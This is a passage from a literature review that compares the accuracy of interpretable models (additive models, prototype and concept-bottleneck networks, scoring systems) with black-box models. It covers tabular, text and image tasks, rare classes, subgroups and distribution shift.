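Even the most elaborate additive models here have errors more than 20% larger than XGBoost's, and it is doubtful whether anyone can read models that complex. Koike argues that the surfaces an EBM learns are so irregular that a practitioner cannot interpret them or check them against what experts know. CALM's developers acknowledge that a reader can use two of their model's curves for a feature at a glance, but not eight.

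CALM's developers also tested this in an online study, where 25 participants answered questions about how the hour affects predicted rentals. Participants got 54% right from CALM's curves and 34% right from a main curve with pairwise surfaces. The 13 who called themselves advanced or expert did no better with the surfaces, getting 31% right. The study was small, everyone saw CALM first, and the developers had an interest in the outcome, but 34% is still a poor score for a format that the literature routinely calls a glass box.

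The additive model that ties with black boxes on classification is often not the easiest to read. Across the 24 datasets, the EBM with pairwise terms needed about 15 surfaces on average. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken, 2026) also observes that architectures with additive constraints often have less predictive power than more complex models.

Interpretable models compare better with black boxes on small datasets. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) ranked an EBM with just four interaction terms against five other models on regression tasks with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features. By mean absolute error, the EBM's average rank was 2.26, well ahead of XGBoost's 3.30. Average rank doesn't show how large the differences in error were. With four interaction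 terms and fewer than ten curves, the EBM is small enough to read.

However, TabPFN had the best average rank, 1.63. Jia and colleagues had used this black box to find the four interactions.

### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a transformer that its developers train once on a huge number of synthetic tables. Given the labelled and unlabelled rows of a new dataset, it predicts the missing labels without further training. TabICL works similarly. According to *Tabular Machine Learning* on Codesota, a site that tracks benchmarks, the version of TabPFN published in *Nature* in 2025 needed 2.8 seconds to beat ensembles tuned for four hours, on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Kruschel and colleagues first posted their comparison in September 2024, before that version appeared.

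The usual yardstick is now TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets. It rates models by Elo, the system used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means an expected win on about 64% of datasets and a lead of 400 points on about 91%. In November 2026, *TabAbax* (2026) listed these ratings for models with default settings:

| Model | Elo | Average distance from the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 4.4% |
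| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,626 | 11.7% |
| TabICLv2 | 1,561 | 12.5% |

The last column shows how much lower the best method's error is than the listed method's, averaged across datasets. It complements Elo, which counts wins regardless of margin.

The best models are improving quickly, so older models fall behind even if they don't change. TabPFN-3 dates from May 2026 and TabPFN-3.5 from September, and the newer version's 233-point lead implies that it should win on about 79% of datasets. TabICLv2's distance from the best method was a little under 8% in May, if one combines the classification and regression results in *TabPFN-3* (2026). It was 11.8% in September, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), and 12.5% in November.

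Foundation models also lead on other benchmarks. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, from the newsletter mindfulmodeler, reports that the newest foundation models have an overall win rate of about 83% by accuracy against boosted trees and tuned neural networks on TabBench V2, a set of classification datasets. The consultancy AIMultiple reports average AUROC on its own benchmark. On datasets of 1,001 to 10,000 rows that mix numbers and categories, the foundation model LimiX-2 scores 85.5% and the best classical model, CatBoost, scores 83.4%. On purely numeric datasets with more than 10,000 rows, the top three foundation models average 99.6% and XGBoost averages 97.0%.

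This means that additive models no longer match the best black box just by matching boosted trees, and they may not match boosted trees either. Codesota reports that the EBM was about 160 Elo points below LightGBM, another boosted-tree method, on TabArena in mid-2026, which implies that the EBM beats LightGBM on roughly 28% of datasets. Simple models can still come fairly close on easy data. In AIMultiple's results for numeric datasets of up to 1,000 rows, logistic regression scores 91.2% and the leading foundation model scores 93.7%. On small datasets that also contain categories, logistic regression drops to 77.5%.

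A boosted tree is still a valid comparator for a hospital or bank that would otherwise use one. But the general claim that interpretable models match black boxes on tabular data dates from when black boxes were weaker, so we can't assume it holds for current ones.

### Text

*Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Atrey, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) studied how well models infer star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews. It used 10,000 reviews from each of four product categories, with equal numbers of each rating from one to five stars, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

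The researchers' most readable model was VADER, a fixed list of words with sentiment scores and a few rules. It got between 25% and 32% of ratings right. They trained logistic regression and a small neural network on word counts, with less weight on common words. The least readable model was a version of BERT, a language model from 2018, that other developers had already trained to rate product reviews.

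| Product category | VADER | Logistic regression | Small neural network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and accessories | 28.8% | 48.1% | 48.8% | 53.8% |
| Office products | 31.9% | 53.8% | 54.6% | 55.8% |
| Automotive | 27.9% | 49.9% | 48.1% | 55.1% |
| Video games | 24.9% | 50.2% | 51.6% | 53.5% |

Logistic regression averages 50.5%, nearly the same as the small network's 50.8%. It trails BERT by 2 to 6 points. Atrey and colleagues conclude that accuracy generally improves as interpretability decreases, but not at every step.

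These models differ in more than readability. BERT had been trained on other text and other product reviews, while logistic regression was trained only on the reviews in the study. VADER was designed for social media and never trained on ratings, so its low scores are weak evidence about readable models in general. The best average in the table's setup, 55.4%, came from logistic regression with BERT's predicted rating as an extra input. Because that model is a readable last step on top of a black box, its score cannot count as a win for readable models.

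The study's interpretability score has problems too. Twenty experts rated each model's simplicity, transparency and explainability, and the rest of the score depends on the number of parameters. The paper gives logistic regression three parameters, but a version that works on word counts has a weight for every word in its vocabulary for each of the five possible star ratings. A person could look up why one review got four stars, but could hardly keep the whole model in mind.

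Four product categories from one retailer are a narrow basis for any claim about text. The comparison also includes no model stronger than BERT, which is far weaker than current language models. Those newer models raise separate questions because they output text rather than labels.

### Images

Image studies usually compare an interpretable network with its backbone, the ordinary network it was built from. This isolates the accuracy lost by adding the interpretable structure, and that loss varies by method.

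B-cos networks come closest to parity. In their 2023 follow-up paper, *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle and colleagues report that a B-cos version of ResNet-50 classifies 75.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 76.1% for the standard version. With the smaller ResNet-18, the B-cos version is about one percentage point less accurate. Both comparisons use the full 1,000-class ImageNet, and most readable image models have no comparable results at that scale. However, B-cos networks are readable only in a weaker sense, with a separate summary for each image.

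Prototype networks lose more accuracy, though not always. Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on 200 bird species, using photographs cropped to the bird. With a VGG-19 backbone it scored 78.0%, and the ordinary network scored 75.1%. With ResNet-34 it scored 79.2%, and the ordinary network 82.3%. They call the two kinds of model comparable and put the largest loss at 3.5 points, which is well outside a one-point margin. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but with ten prototypes per species in each network, the combined model has about 6,000 prototypes. They tested the method on birds and cars, not on ImageNet.

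Concept bottlenecks show a similar loss of accuracy. Koh and colleagues' jointly trained model misclassified about 20% of the birds in the same collection, compared with about 17% for a standard network. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck did slightly better than the standard model. Both datasets came with human annotations of the concepts, which ImageNet lacks. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) instead used a language model to list relevant concepts and an image-text model to recognise them. Their bottleneck reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for its ResNet-50 backbone alone. Some of that loss may come from concepts missing from the list.

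Part of the accuracy loss also comes from keeping the model readable. Oikarinen and colleagues force most weights between concepts and classes to zero, so that each class depends on a few dozen concepts at most. When they made the last layer of the ordinary network equally sparse, without any concepts, its accuracy fell to 74.4%. Sparsity alone would therefore account for nearly two of the 4.2 points that the label-free model loses.

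The choice of backbone limits all these results. ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and by 2022 the best black-box classifiers had passed 90% on ImageNet. A B-cos ResNet-50 comes within 0.2 points of its backbone, which is good evidence that alignment reduces accuracy very little in that architecture, but it is still about 15 points behind the best black boxes of 2022.

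## Do interpretable models do as well on rare classes and small subgroups?

Rare cases that come from the same source as the training data are the mildest part of the tail. They include uncommon outcomes, such as fraudulent payments, and people from small groups. Researchers have compared interpretable models with black boxes on rare outcomes in tabular data, with mixed results. Almost no studies compare them directly on small subgroups or rare image classes, so most of the evidence there comes from experiments that simplify a model and check where it gets worse.

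### Rare outcomes in tables

For rare outcomes, AUROC is more informative than accuracy but can still hide large differences in precision, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients die and that two models each flag 80 of those 100. One model also flags 2% of the survivors (198 false alarms) and the other flags 5% (495 false alarms). These rates differ by only three percentage points, but the first model's precision is 29% and the second's is 14%. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision across all levels of recall, the share of deaths that a model flags. A model that ranks patients at random would score about 0.01 here, the share of patients who die, whereas its AUROC would be 0.5.

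EBMs come close to black boxes in some of these comparisons. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (2022), an EBM with 67 curves scored 0.119 on precision-recall area. A gradient-boosted model with all 1,423 available features scored 0.123, a difference much smaller than the spread of either score. Logistic regression scored 0.092 and a recurrent neural network 0.095.

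*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared nine kinds of additive model with a random forest and XGBoost on ten datasets. On a dataset of 284,807 payments, of which 0.17% were fraudulent, an EBM without pairwise terms had an AUROC of 98.0%, compared with 97.3% for XGBoost and 96.2% for the forest. Each test set held only about 70 frauds, so the EBM's lead may be due to chance. On three hospital datasets where 10% to 12% of patients died, the EBM led on one and trailed on the other two, by 2.6 points in one case. In *Predictive Models for Kidney Offer Acceptance* (2026), XGBoost had higher average precision than every other model, including an EBM.

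Logistic regression does worse, and sometimes the gap shows only in the precision-recall figures. In *Early mortality prediction after severe trauma using ensemble machine learning* (2025), it nearly matched a random forest on AUROC (0.917 and 0.927) but not on precision-recall area (0.792 and 0.904). The published rates imply a test set of about 102 patients, 16 of whom died. At the cut-off used, both models identified 11 of the deaths, but logistic regression also predicted death for five survivors and the forest for none, a difference of only five patients.

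*Toward practical screening of mortality risk* (2026) found a similar pattern in a US health survey. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.858 and XGBoost 0.866. But when the researchers set each model's cut-off so that 40% of the people it flagged had died, tree ensembles caught 68% to 74% of the deaths and logistic regression caught far fewer. In *Machine learning-based prediction of prolonged length of stay in older patients* (2026), however, the two models had nearly the same area under the precision-recall curve, 0.496 for logistic regression and 0.502 for XGBoost. On the corporate defaults in *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (2026), logistic regression's area was 0.016, barely better than random ranking, which would score about 0.014 because 1.4% of the firms defaulted.

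These studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of rarity. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) comes closer. The researchers took six large credit datasets and gradually removed defaults, giving every model the same rows at each step. These are the average AUROCs at the two ends of the range:

| Model | 15% of customers default | 0.25% default |
|---|---|---|
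| TabPFN-3 | 0.783 | 0.718 |
| CatBoost | 0.770 | 0.683 |
| Logistic regression | 0.716 | 0.689 |

Logistic regression starts well behind but loses the least as defaults are removed. By the end it is level with CatBoost, and TabPFN-3's lead over it has shrunk from 6.7 points to 2.9. This is probably because removing defaults also leaves fewer examples to learn from. The smallest dataset ends up with about 59 defaults, too few for a flexible model to learn much detail. Rarity can therefore favour a simple model when there are also few rare cases. The experiment used the models' standard settings, and tuning might have helped CatBoost. It also included no additive model.

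The same paper checked calibration, meaning whether predicted risks match observed rates, on 14 unthinned datasets. Averaged across datasets, logistic regression's mean predicted default rate was within 0.1 points of the true rate. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on every dataset, by 1.4 points on average, and CatBoost predicted 1.3 points too many. Logistic regression's advantage is partly built in, because fitting its intercept makes its average prediction match the training data. Analysts can also recalibrate a black box afterwards. In the US health survey, logistic regression's predicted risks were less exaggerated than XGBoost's, but a random forest's were better scaled than either.

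There is less evidence on other kinds of readable model. *ECSEL* (2026) introduces a classifier that consists of a readable equation. On a liver-disease dataset, its recall on the minority class was 36 percentage points higher than XGBoost's, and its F1 score was also higher, but tree ensembles did better on the two most imbalanced datasets. Single decision trees ranked behind XGBoost on intensive-care data in *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025), and Billa and colleagues found that optimised sparse trees are sensitive to class imbalance. Some benchmarks don't test readable trees. *Beyond Rebalancing* (2025), for example, sets no limit on tree depth, so its trees can grow far too large to follow.

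Searches of arXiv and PubMed found few other comparisons that report precision-recall or calibration for a modern interpretable model. Those searches did not fully cover fraud detection or additive models for credit default, so more evidence may exist in those areas.

### Small groups and the features they depend on

Accurate predictions for a small group may depend on a feature that matters for hardly anyone else. Suppose a blood test is informative only for patients with a certain rare disease, who make up 1% of the data, and that it raises a model's accuracy on them from 60% to 90%. Omitting the test lowers average accuracy by only 0.3 points, so a model designed to use few features may well leave it out.

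Chang and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing two versions of the EBM. The standard version adjusts each feature in turn, while the sparser version always adjusts whichever feature reduces error most, so its predictions depend mostly on a few strong features. The two versions have almost the same AUROC when predicting re-offending on the COMPAS data and income above $50,000 on the Adult data. The table gives their cross-entropy loss, which is higher when a model assigns a low probability to the actual outcome.

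| Data and group | People | Standard EBM | Sparser EBM | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, everyone | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.5% |
| COMPAS, white | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.0% |
| COMPAS, Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.5% |
| COMPAS, Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.3% |
| Adult, everyone | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | +5.3% |
| Adult, white | 27,816 | 0.277 | 0.291 | +5.2% |
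| Adult, Native American | 311 | 0.204 | 0.219 | +7.1% |
| Adult, other race | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | +19.1% |

The sparser model's loss rises most in some of the smallest groups, but the effect is smaller than the percentage increases suggest. For the 31 Asian defendants, the probability the model typically gave to the true outcome fell from 62.5% to 60.7%. For the "other race" group in the income data, it fell from 87.2% to 84.9%. The groups of 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants are also too small to support much of a conclusion, and the loss for the Native American defendants went down.

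The researchers also removed single features from the standard EBM. Their firmest result is for women in the income data, who are not a small group. Removing sex raised loss by 5.8% for the 10,771 women and by 1.5% for the 21,790 men. Removing race barely changed the overall loss on either dataset, but raised it by about 6% for Asian defendants in one and for Native Americans in the other.

These results are a good reason to prefer an additive model that uses many features over one that uses few, even though it gives people more to read. But the subgroup comparison includes only interpretable models. Chang and colleagues did not report how XGBoost or the random forest did on the same groups, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the standard EBM matches them there.

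### Why a simpler score can disadvantage a group

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that simplification can harm a disadvantaged group even when every feature means the same thing for everyone. In their model, a decision-maker ranks applicants and admits the top ones. Each applicant has features x and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. An applicant's true merit f(x) depends on the features alone, but favourable features are less common in group D. Formally, if μ(x, A) and μ(x, D) are the shares of the population with features x in each group, then

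μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D) whenever f(x) > f(x′).

A simple score ignores some features. It puts applicants who match on the remaining features into one cell and gives each of them the cell's average merit. Short decision trees and models restricted to a few yes-or-no features work this way.

Their example is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose that 1,000 applicants look identical apart from their essays, and that merit is the chance of graduating:

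| Essay | Applicants from A | Applicants from D | Chance of graduating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 600 | 100 | 90% |
| Weak | 200 | 100 | 50% |

Without the essays, everyone gets the same score, 78%. If the college has 100 places and fills them at random, it can expect 78 graduates and 20 students from group D. If it instead admits the 100 applicants from group D with strong essays, it can expect 90 graduates. If it has more places, it can admit these 100 first and fill the rest at random from everyone else. With 500 places, this raises the expected graduation rate from 78% to 79.3% and the expected number of students from group D from 100 to about 144. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple score, some more complex rule does at least as well on both merit and group D's share at every admission rate, and strictly better on both at some rate.

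Their other theorem is about the incentive to use group membership. A college that reads the essays gains nothing by knowing an applicant's group. If it stops reading them, group membership helps predict who will graduate, because 80% of applicants from group A graduate, compared with 70% from group D. With 800 places, a college that cares only about graduation would then admit all of group A and reject all of group D, including the 100 with strong essays.

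A black box does not necessarily treat group D better than the simple score does. The improved rule in the theorem uses group membership to favour group D. Training a model only for accuracy does not reward this, and the law may forbid it. If the college has 700 places and ranks applicants by their true merit, it admits everyone with a strong essay, and group D's share is 14%, compared with 20% under the simple score. The theorem also concerns who gets admitted, while parity concerns how accurate the predictions are for each group. In this example, the simple score's average error is 20 points for group D and 16 for group A, but different numbers could make the error larger for group A.

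Empirical work gives no general rule for the trade-off between fairness and simplicity. The review *SoK* (2023) calls the relationship complex and dependent on the data. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2022) compared readable trees with more complex models under the same limit on disparity between groups. The trees were about 4.2 percentage points less accurate than the best complex models, well outside a one-point margin.

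One way to avoid such losses is a hybrid model, which uses readable rules where they work and passes the remaining cases to a black box. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) trained thousands of these hybrids on three datasets and measured how often the rules covered each demographic group. In some models the rules covered nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. On the COMPAS data, the rules from one of the hybrid methods generally covered African-American defendants less often than other defendants. Training with a limit on the difference in coverage between groups reduced that difference with little effect on accuracy. Without such a limit, a hybrid can match a black box on a small group simply because its own black-box component is making that group's predictions.

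### What pruned networks lose

Pruning, in which engineers set a network's least important weights to zero to save memory and computation, is the closest thing to a controlled test of simplification. The pruned and unpruned versions share an architecture and training data, so comparing them can show where a model gets worse when it has less capacity. But pruned networks are not interpretable models. Nobody can read the more than two million weights left in a ResNet-50 after 90% are removed.

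In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet at each level of pruning, then counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the overall average.

| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes affected, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
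| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

Removing half the weights lowers overall accuracy by less than one point, which many analysts would call a tie, but it affects 170 of the 1,000 classes. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 50 classes by chance, so the count at 30% pruning is little evidence of a real effect, but the counts at higher pruning levels are far above 50. The classes that lost accuracy lost much more, on average, than the others gained.

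Some of this lost accuracy may not matter. The researchers identified the images on which pruned and unpruned networks usually disagreed, and asked 85 people to examine a sample. About 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images. They also showed several objects more often (59% versus 40%). This fits Feldman's account of memorization, in which a model with less capacity loses both useful rare examples and worthless ones.

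A follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* by Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), studied a network that classified celebrities in photographs as blond or not blond. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which the network wrongly called men blond rose by 49.5%, compared with 6.3% for women.

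That contrast is smaller in absolute terms. The false-positive rate rose from 0.93% to 1.39% for men and from 4.12% to 4.38% for women. The share of blond people that the network missed rose by about 5 percentage points for men and 8 for women. The unpruned network had already missed 63% of blond men, so a readable model could match it on this group and still miss most of them.

*How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* (2023) found that pruning could remove up to 60% of the weights in chest X-ray networks before overall performance dropped. A disease's frequency strongly predicted how soon and how badly pruning affected its classification, and the rarest diseases were affected most. In *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) trace the unequal damage partly to how close a group's cases lie to the model's decision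 boundary, where a small change can flip a prediction. They also propose a training method that reduces the disparity.

Moderate pruning doesn't always hurt particular groups. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which disparities appeared only at high sparsity, and *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) found that unpruned models amplify bias too. For language models, *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) calls earlier findings on subgroups mixed or contradictory. It is better established that compression changes individual answers. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites an experiment in which quantization, which stores weights less precisely, switched 5% to 13.6% of answers between right and wrong while lowering average accuracy by less than 2%.

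These experiments make it plausible that restricting a model's capacity hurts performance on rare cases first. They are weaker evidence about interpretable models, because pruning removes weights without regard to what they represent, while the designer of an additive or concept-based model can choose to keep a feature that matters for predictions about a small group.

### Rare classes in images

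Black boxes do poorly on rare image classes. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition to classify chest X-rays, every team's model did much worse on diseases found in fewer than 1% of images than on common ones. Interpretable models might have an advantage on rare classes. For example, a concept bottleneck model could learn beak shapes and wing colours from common birds and use them to recognise a rare species, although its encoder would still have to detect those concepts in the rare bird.

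Nobody seems to have tested this properly. Searches of arXiv for concept bottleneck models and prototype networks on long-tailed classes, rare diseases or worst-performing groups found no clear comparison with a black box. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) evaluates a concept bottleneck model group by group, but it uses a version of Waterbirds with no waterbirds on land in the training images, so it tests distribution shift rather than performance on a small subgroup.

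*Learning Prototype Classifiers for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2023) has the closest result for prototypes. In a standard network, the final layer tends to have larger weights for classes with more training examples, which biases predictions towards common classes. The paper replaces that layer with distances to one learned point per class and matches or beats earlier methods on four long-tailed datasets. However, the learned points are lists of numbers, so a person can't look at them as they could at pieces of training images. ProtoPNet also keeps a weighted last layer, so it may still favour common classes.

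## Do readable models of tables and text hold up when the data shift?

Almost every model gets less accurate when it moves to another hospital, another year or another kind of text. For parity, what matters is whether a readable model loses more than a black box does:

change in gap = (black box − readable model, on shifted data) − (black box − readable model, on ordinary data)

A positive result means that the readable model lost more. A model that loses less can still be less accurate. If a black box drops from 90% to 80% and a readable model from 82% to 78%, the gap shrinks from 8 points to 2, but the black box is still more accurate on both kinds of data. The calculation needs both models' scores on both kinds of data. Studies of tabular data seldom report all four scores, and the text studies that do report them have conflicting results.

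### Readable models ranked against each other

Billa and colleagues ran what is probably the largest test of readable models under shift. They compared nine regression methods on 137 datasets and seven classification methods on 79 two-class datasets, all from a public collection. That took more than 700,000 training runs. They did not retune the models for the shifted tests.

For regression, they sorted each dataset by the value to be predicted and held out each quarter of that range in turn as the test set. For example, a model might train on the cheapest three-quarters of houses and then predict the prices of the most expensive quarter. For classification, they varied the positive class's share of the test set between half and double its share of the whole dataset. If 30% of a dataset is positive, the test set can be as much as 60% positive, which leaves the remaining data 20% positive.

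On ordinary data, the EBM was the best regression method, followed by symbolic regression, polynomial regression and IGANN, an additive model that uses small neural networks to learn its curves. Under shift, the EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest, while polynomial regression and decision trees fell in the ranking. LASSO, a linear regression that pushes many weights to zero, held up better than most. Among the classifiers, the EBM was slightly ahead in both settings and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, was poor, but the rest overlapped too much to rank.

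Trees do poorly in the regression test because a regression tree predicts the average of some training cases. If it is trained on only the cheapest three-quarters of the houses, it prices every house in the top quarter too low. The study's score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the test set's average. A tree cannot score above 0 on the top or bottom quarter, however well it fits the rest. An EBM can predict values outside the training range because it adds up curves. For example, a house that combines the best location with the largest floor area can get a higher total than any house in the training data.

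The rankings don't show how well the leaders did, so the EBM could come first on a dataset where all nine models did poorly. The classification test is also mild in one respect, because it changes how common each class is but not what the cases look like. A classifier that relied on a hospital's equipment or routine would still have the same cues available in the test set.

The study includes no black box, which is its main limitation for judging parity. It helps someone who has already decided to use a readable model choose one, but it cannot show whether choosing a readable model over a black box sacrifices more accuracy under shift than on ordinary data. Choosing among readable models is also harder under shift. Billa and colleagues could predict fairly well from a dataset's properties which of two regression methods would do better on ordinary data, but their predictions were less reliable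 under shift, especially when comparing linear and additive models.

### Beyond the training range

Some shifts move a feature outside its range in the training data. Predictions then depend on the form of the model, and models that agree closely on the training data can disagree completely outside that range.

Suppose that a clinic wants to predict how many minutes patients will spend there from the number x who arrive per hour, and that its records cover 0 to 10 arrivals. Three candidate models are

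linear: 19.5 + x

quadratic: 20 + 0.6x + 0.04x²

symbolic formula: 600 / (30 − x)

Between 0 and 10 arrivals, these differ by at most about half a minute, so no realistic amount of data from that range would be enough to tell them apart. A boosted additive curve, such as an EBM's, would follow the same data in small steps. The table shows what each predicts on busier days.

| Arrivals per hour | Linear | Quadratic | Symbolic formula | Boosted additive curve |
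|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (in range) | 24.5 | 24 | 24 | about 24 |
| 10 (edge of range) | 29.5 | 30 | 30 | about 30 |
| 20 | 39.5 | 48 | 60 | about 30 |
| 29 | 48.5 | 71 | 600 | about 30 |
| 35 | 54.5 | 90 | −120 | about 30 |

The boosted curve stays flat beyond its last step because steps can only occur between values in the training data. The linear term keeps rising at the same rate. The formula shoots up as arrivals approach 30 and gives a negative time past that point.

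Any of these could be the best guess for 20 arrivals. If the clinic can treat at most 30 patients an hour, stays will rise sharply as it nears that limit, and only the formula predicts this. If managers call in extra staff on busy days, the flat curve may be closest. The training data contain no busy days, so someone who knows the clinic has to choose.

Black-box boosted trees such as XGBoost have the same problem. They also split only between training values, so their predictions go flat outside the training range, although the level can depend on the other features. An EBM and a boosted tree will therefore often make much the same error when one feature goes out of range. A standard ReLU network instead continues in a straight line far enough out in any direction.

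The example is consistent with the rankings by Billa and colleagues, in which polynomial regression fell, using polynomials of degree two or three. It makes the success of symbolic regression more surprising, since those formulas could contain division, exponentials and logarithms. Symbolic regression may have done well because the search penalised complexity and the chosen formulas stayed short. The scoring may also have helped, because each dataset's score is the median over four test folds, so one disastrous fold barely affects it, and a ranking cannot put a method lower than last. A formula that occasionally predicts −120 minutes would therefore drop little in the rankings, even though it could do real damage in a clinic.

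### Black boxes tested without a readable rival

The standard benchmark for shifted tables includes no readable models. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in which the test population differs from the training population. They tuned and tested 19 methods, all of them boosted trees or neural networks, including some designed to resist shift.

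The best boosted trees, which are black boxes, lost 34.5 percentage points in accuracy when they predicted pupils' answers at new schools. They lost 6.3 points when predicting deaths in intensive care for patients with a different type of insurance, 5.9 when predicting readmission for patients who had come to hospital by a different route, and 1.3 when predicting income in a new region.

Across tasks and methods, accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data had a correlation of 0.81. Gardner and colleagues conclude that improving accuracy on ordinary data is likely to improve it on shifted data. If readable models followed the same trend, those that matched black boxes on ordinary data would usually come close to matching them on shifted data. However, a correlation across 15 tasks largely reflects that some tasks are easier than others, so it is little help in predicting which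 of two nearly equal models will do better on one task. Even copies of a single network that perform equally well on ordinary data can perform differently under shift.

The benchmark also shows that a small drop in accuracy under shift doesn't necessarily mean a model is robust. The methods designed to resist shift had smaller drops mainly because they were less accurate on ordinary data, and they were no more accurate on the shifted data. A LASSO or a short scorecard could look robust for the same reason.

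Adding an EBM and a scoring system to TableShift would be an obvious next experiment, though the comparison would slightly favour them. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which well-tuned baseline models lost a significant amount of accuracy, so the readable models would be compared with black boxes on tasks chosen partly because black boxes had done badly on them.

For hospitals, the closest evidence is *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023). It introduces GroupFasterRisk, an algorithm that builds short scoring systems for the risk of death in intensive care, and evaluates them on two large databases, MIMIC III and eICU. The scores beat two that hospitals already use, OASIS and SAPS II. They did about as well as a third, APACHE IV, with at most a third as many parameters, and the paper describes them as on par with black boxes. This is encouraging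 because the two databases come from different hospitals, but an overall result of "on par" doesn't show whether the gap between readable scores and black boxes changes with the data. A readable score could lead in one database and trail in the other. Comparisons that report the performance of both a modern additive model and a boosted tree, before and after a move to another hospital or a later year, are hard to find.

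### Text from a new domain

Text offers better comparisons, though the models are readable in different senses. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, studied select-then-predict models, which first select some words of a text and then classify it from those words alone. Readers can therefore be certain which words the classifier used, but they can't see why the model selected those words or how it got from them to a label, because neural networks perform both steps.

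They tested two such models on reviews. HardKuma uses an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, and FRESH uses BERT. They compared each with a counterpart that read the full text. They trained every model on one of six review collections and tested it on that collection and two others. The table shows average F1 scores, multiplied by 100. FRESH's scores are for its best word-selection method.

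| Models and training data | Same domain: full text | Same domain: selected words | New domains: full text | New domains: selected words | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM and HardKuma, trained on Yelp | 96.0 | 92.4 | 82.5 | 72.9 | +6.0 |
| LSTM and HardKuma, other five collections | 74.4 | 71.9 | 59.1 | 58.4 | −1.7 |
| BERT and FRESH, trained on Yelp | 96.9 | 94.0 | 87.7 | 68.7 | +16.1 |
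| BERT and FRESH, other five collections | 78.7 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 70.2 | −0.3 |

On average across five of the six training sets, selecting words lowers scores no more on new domains than on familiar ones, although for some of the five the gap with the full-text model widens by up to a point. The gap widens much more for the sixth, Yelp, a collection of reviews of restaurants and other businesses. FRESH does worst when it is trained on Yelp and tested on single sentences from film reviews, where it scores 59.3 and the full-text model scores 86.8.

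Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that models learn more domain-specific patterns from Yelp because it is so large, with 476,000 training reviews compared with 20,000 or fewer in each of the two film collections. For example, HardKuma keeps 57% of the words in a film sentence when trained on film sentences, but only 14% when trained on Yelp, which may leave out the word that matters if the sentence is short. A full-text model also learns patterns specific to Yelp, but it can still use the words that HardKuma would drop.

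The paper describes the select-then-predict models as comparable to full-text models on new domains because HardKuma's scores did not differ significantly in nine of twelve cases. This is a weaker result than parity. Only seven of the twelve differences are smaller than 3.9 points, so at least two of the nine non-significant ones must be that large or larger. One of the large differences is in HardKuma's favour, so the averages for the other five collections partly reflect differences that cancel out.

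Even a selection that lowers accuracy still matches the model when the data change, whereas a post-hoc account may not. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) simplified parts of small transformers to make them easier to study, and found that the simplified versions matched the originals less closely under several kinds of shift than on familiar data.

A model's score can fall on shifted data partly because the new test is harder. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), an XGBoost detector of AI-written text had an F1 of 96.9 on the benchmark that supplied its training data and 67.2 on a second one. Detectors trained on the second benchmark scored only about 80 there, so perhaps 17 of the 30 lost points reflect a harder test and 13 reflect the shift itself. Comparing interpretable and black-box models on the same shifted test removes much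 of this problem. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) found that classifiers built on readable linguistic features do about as well as detectors that use neural networks, but the classifiers' scores depended heavily on whether their training data included the same type of text and output from the same AI model.

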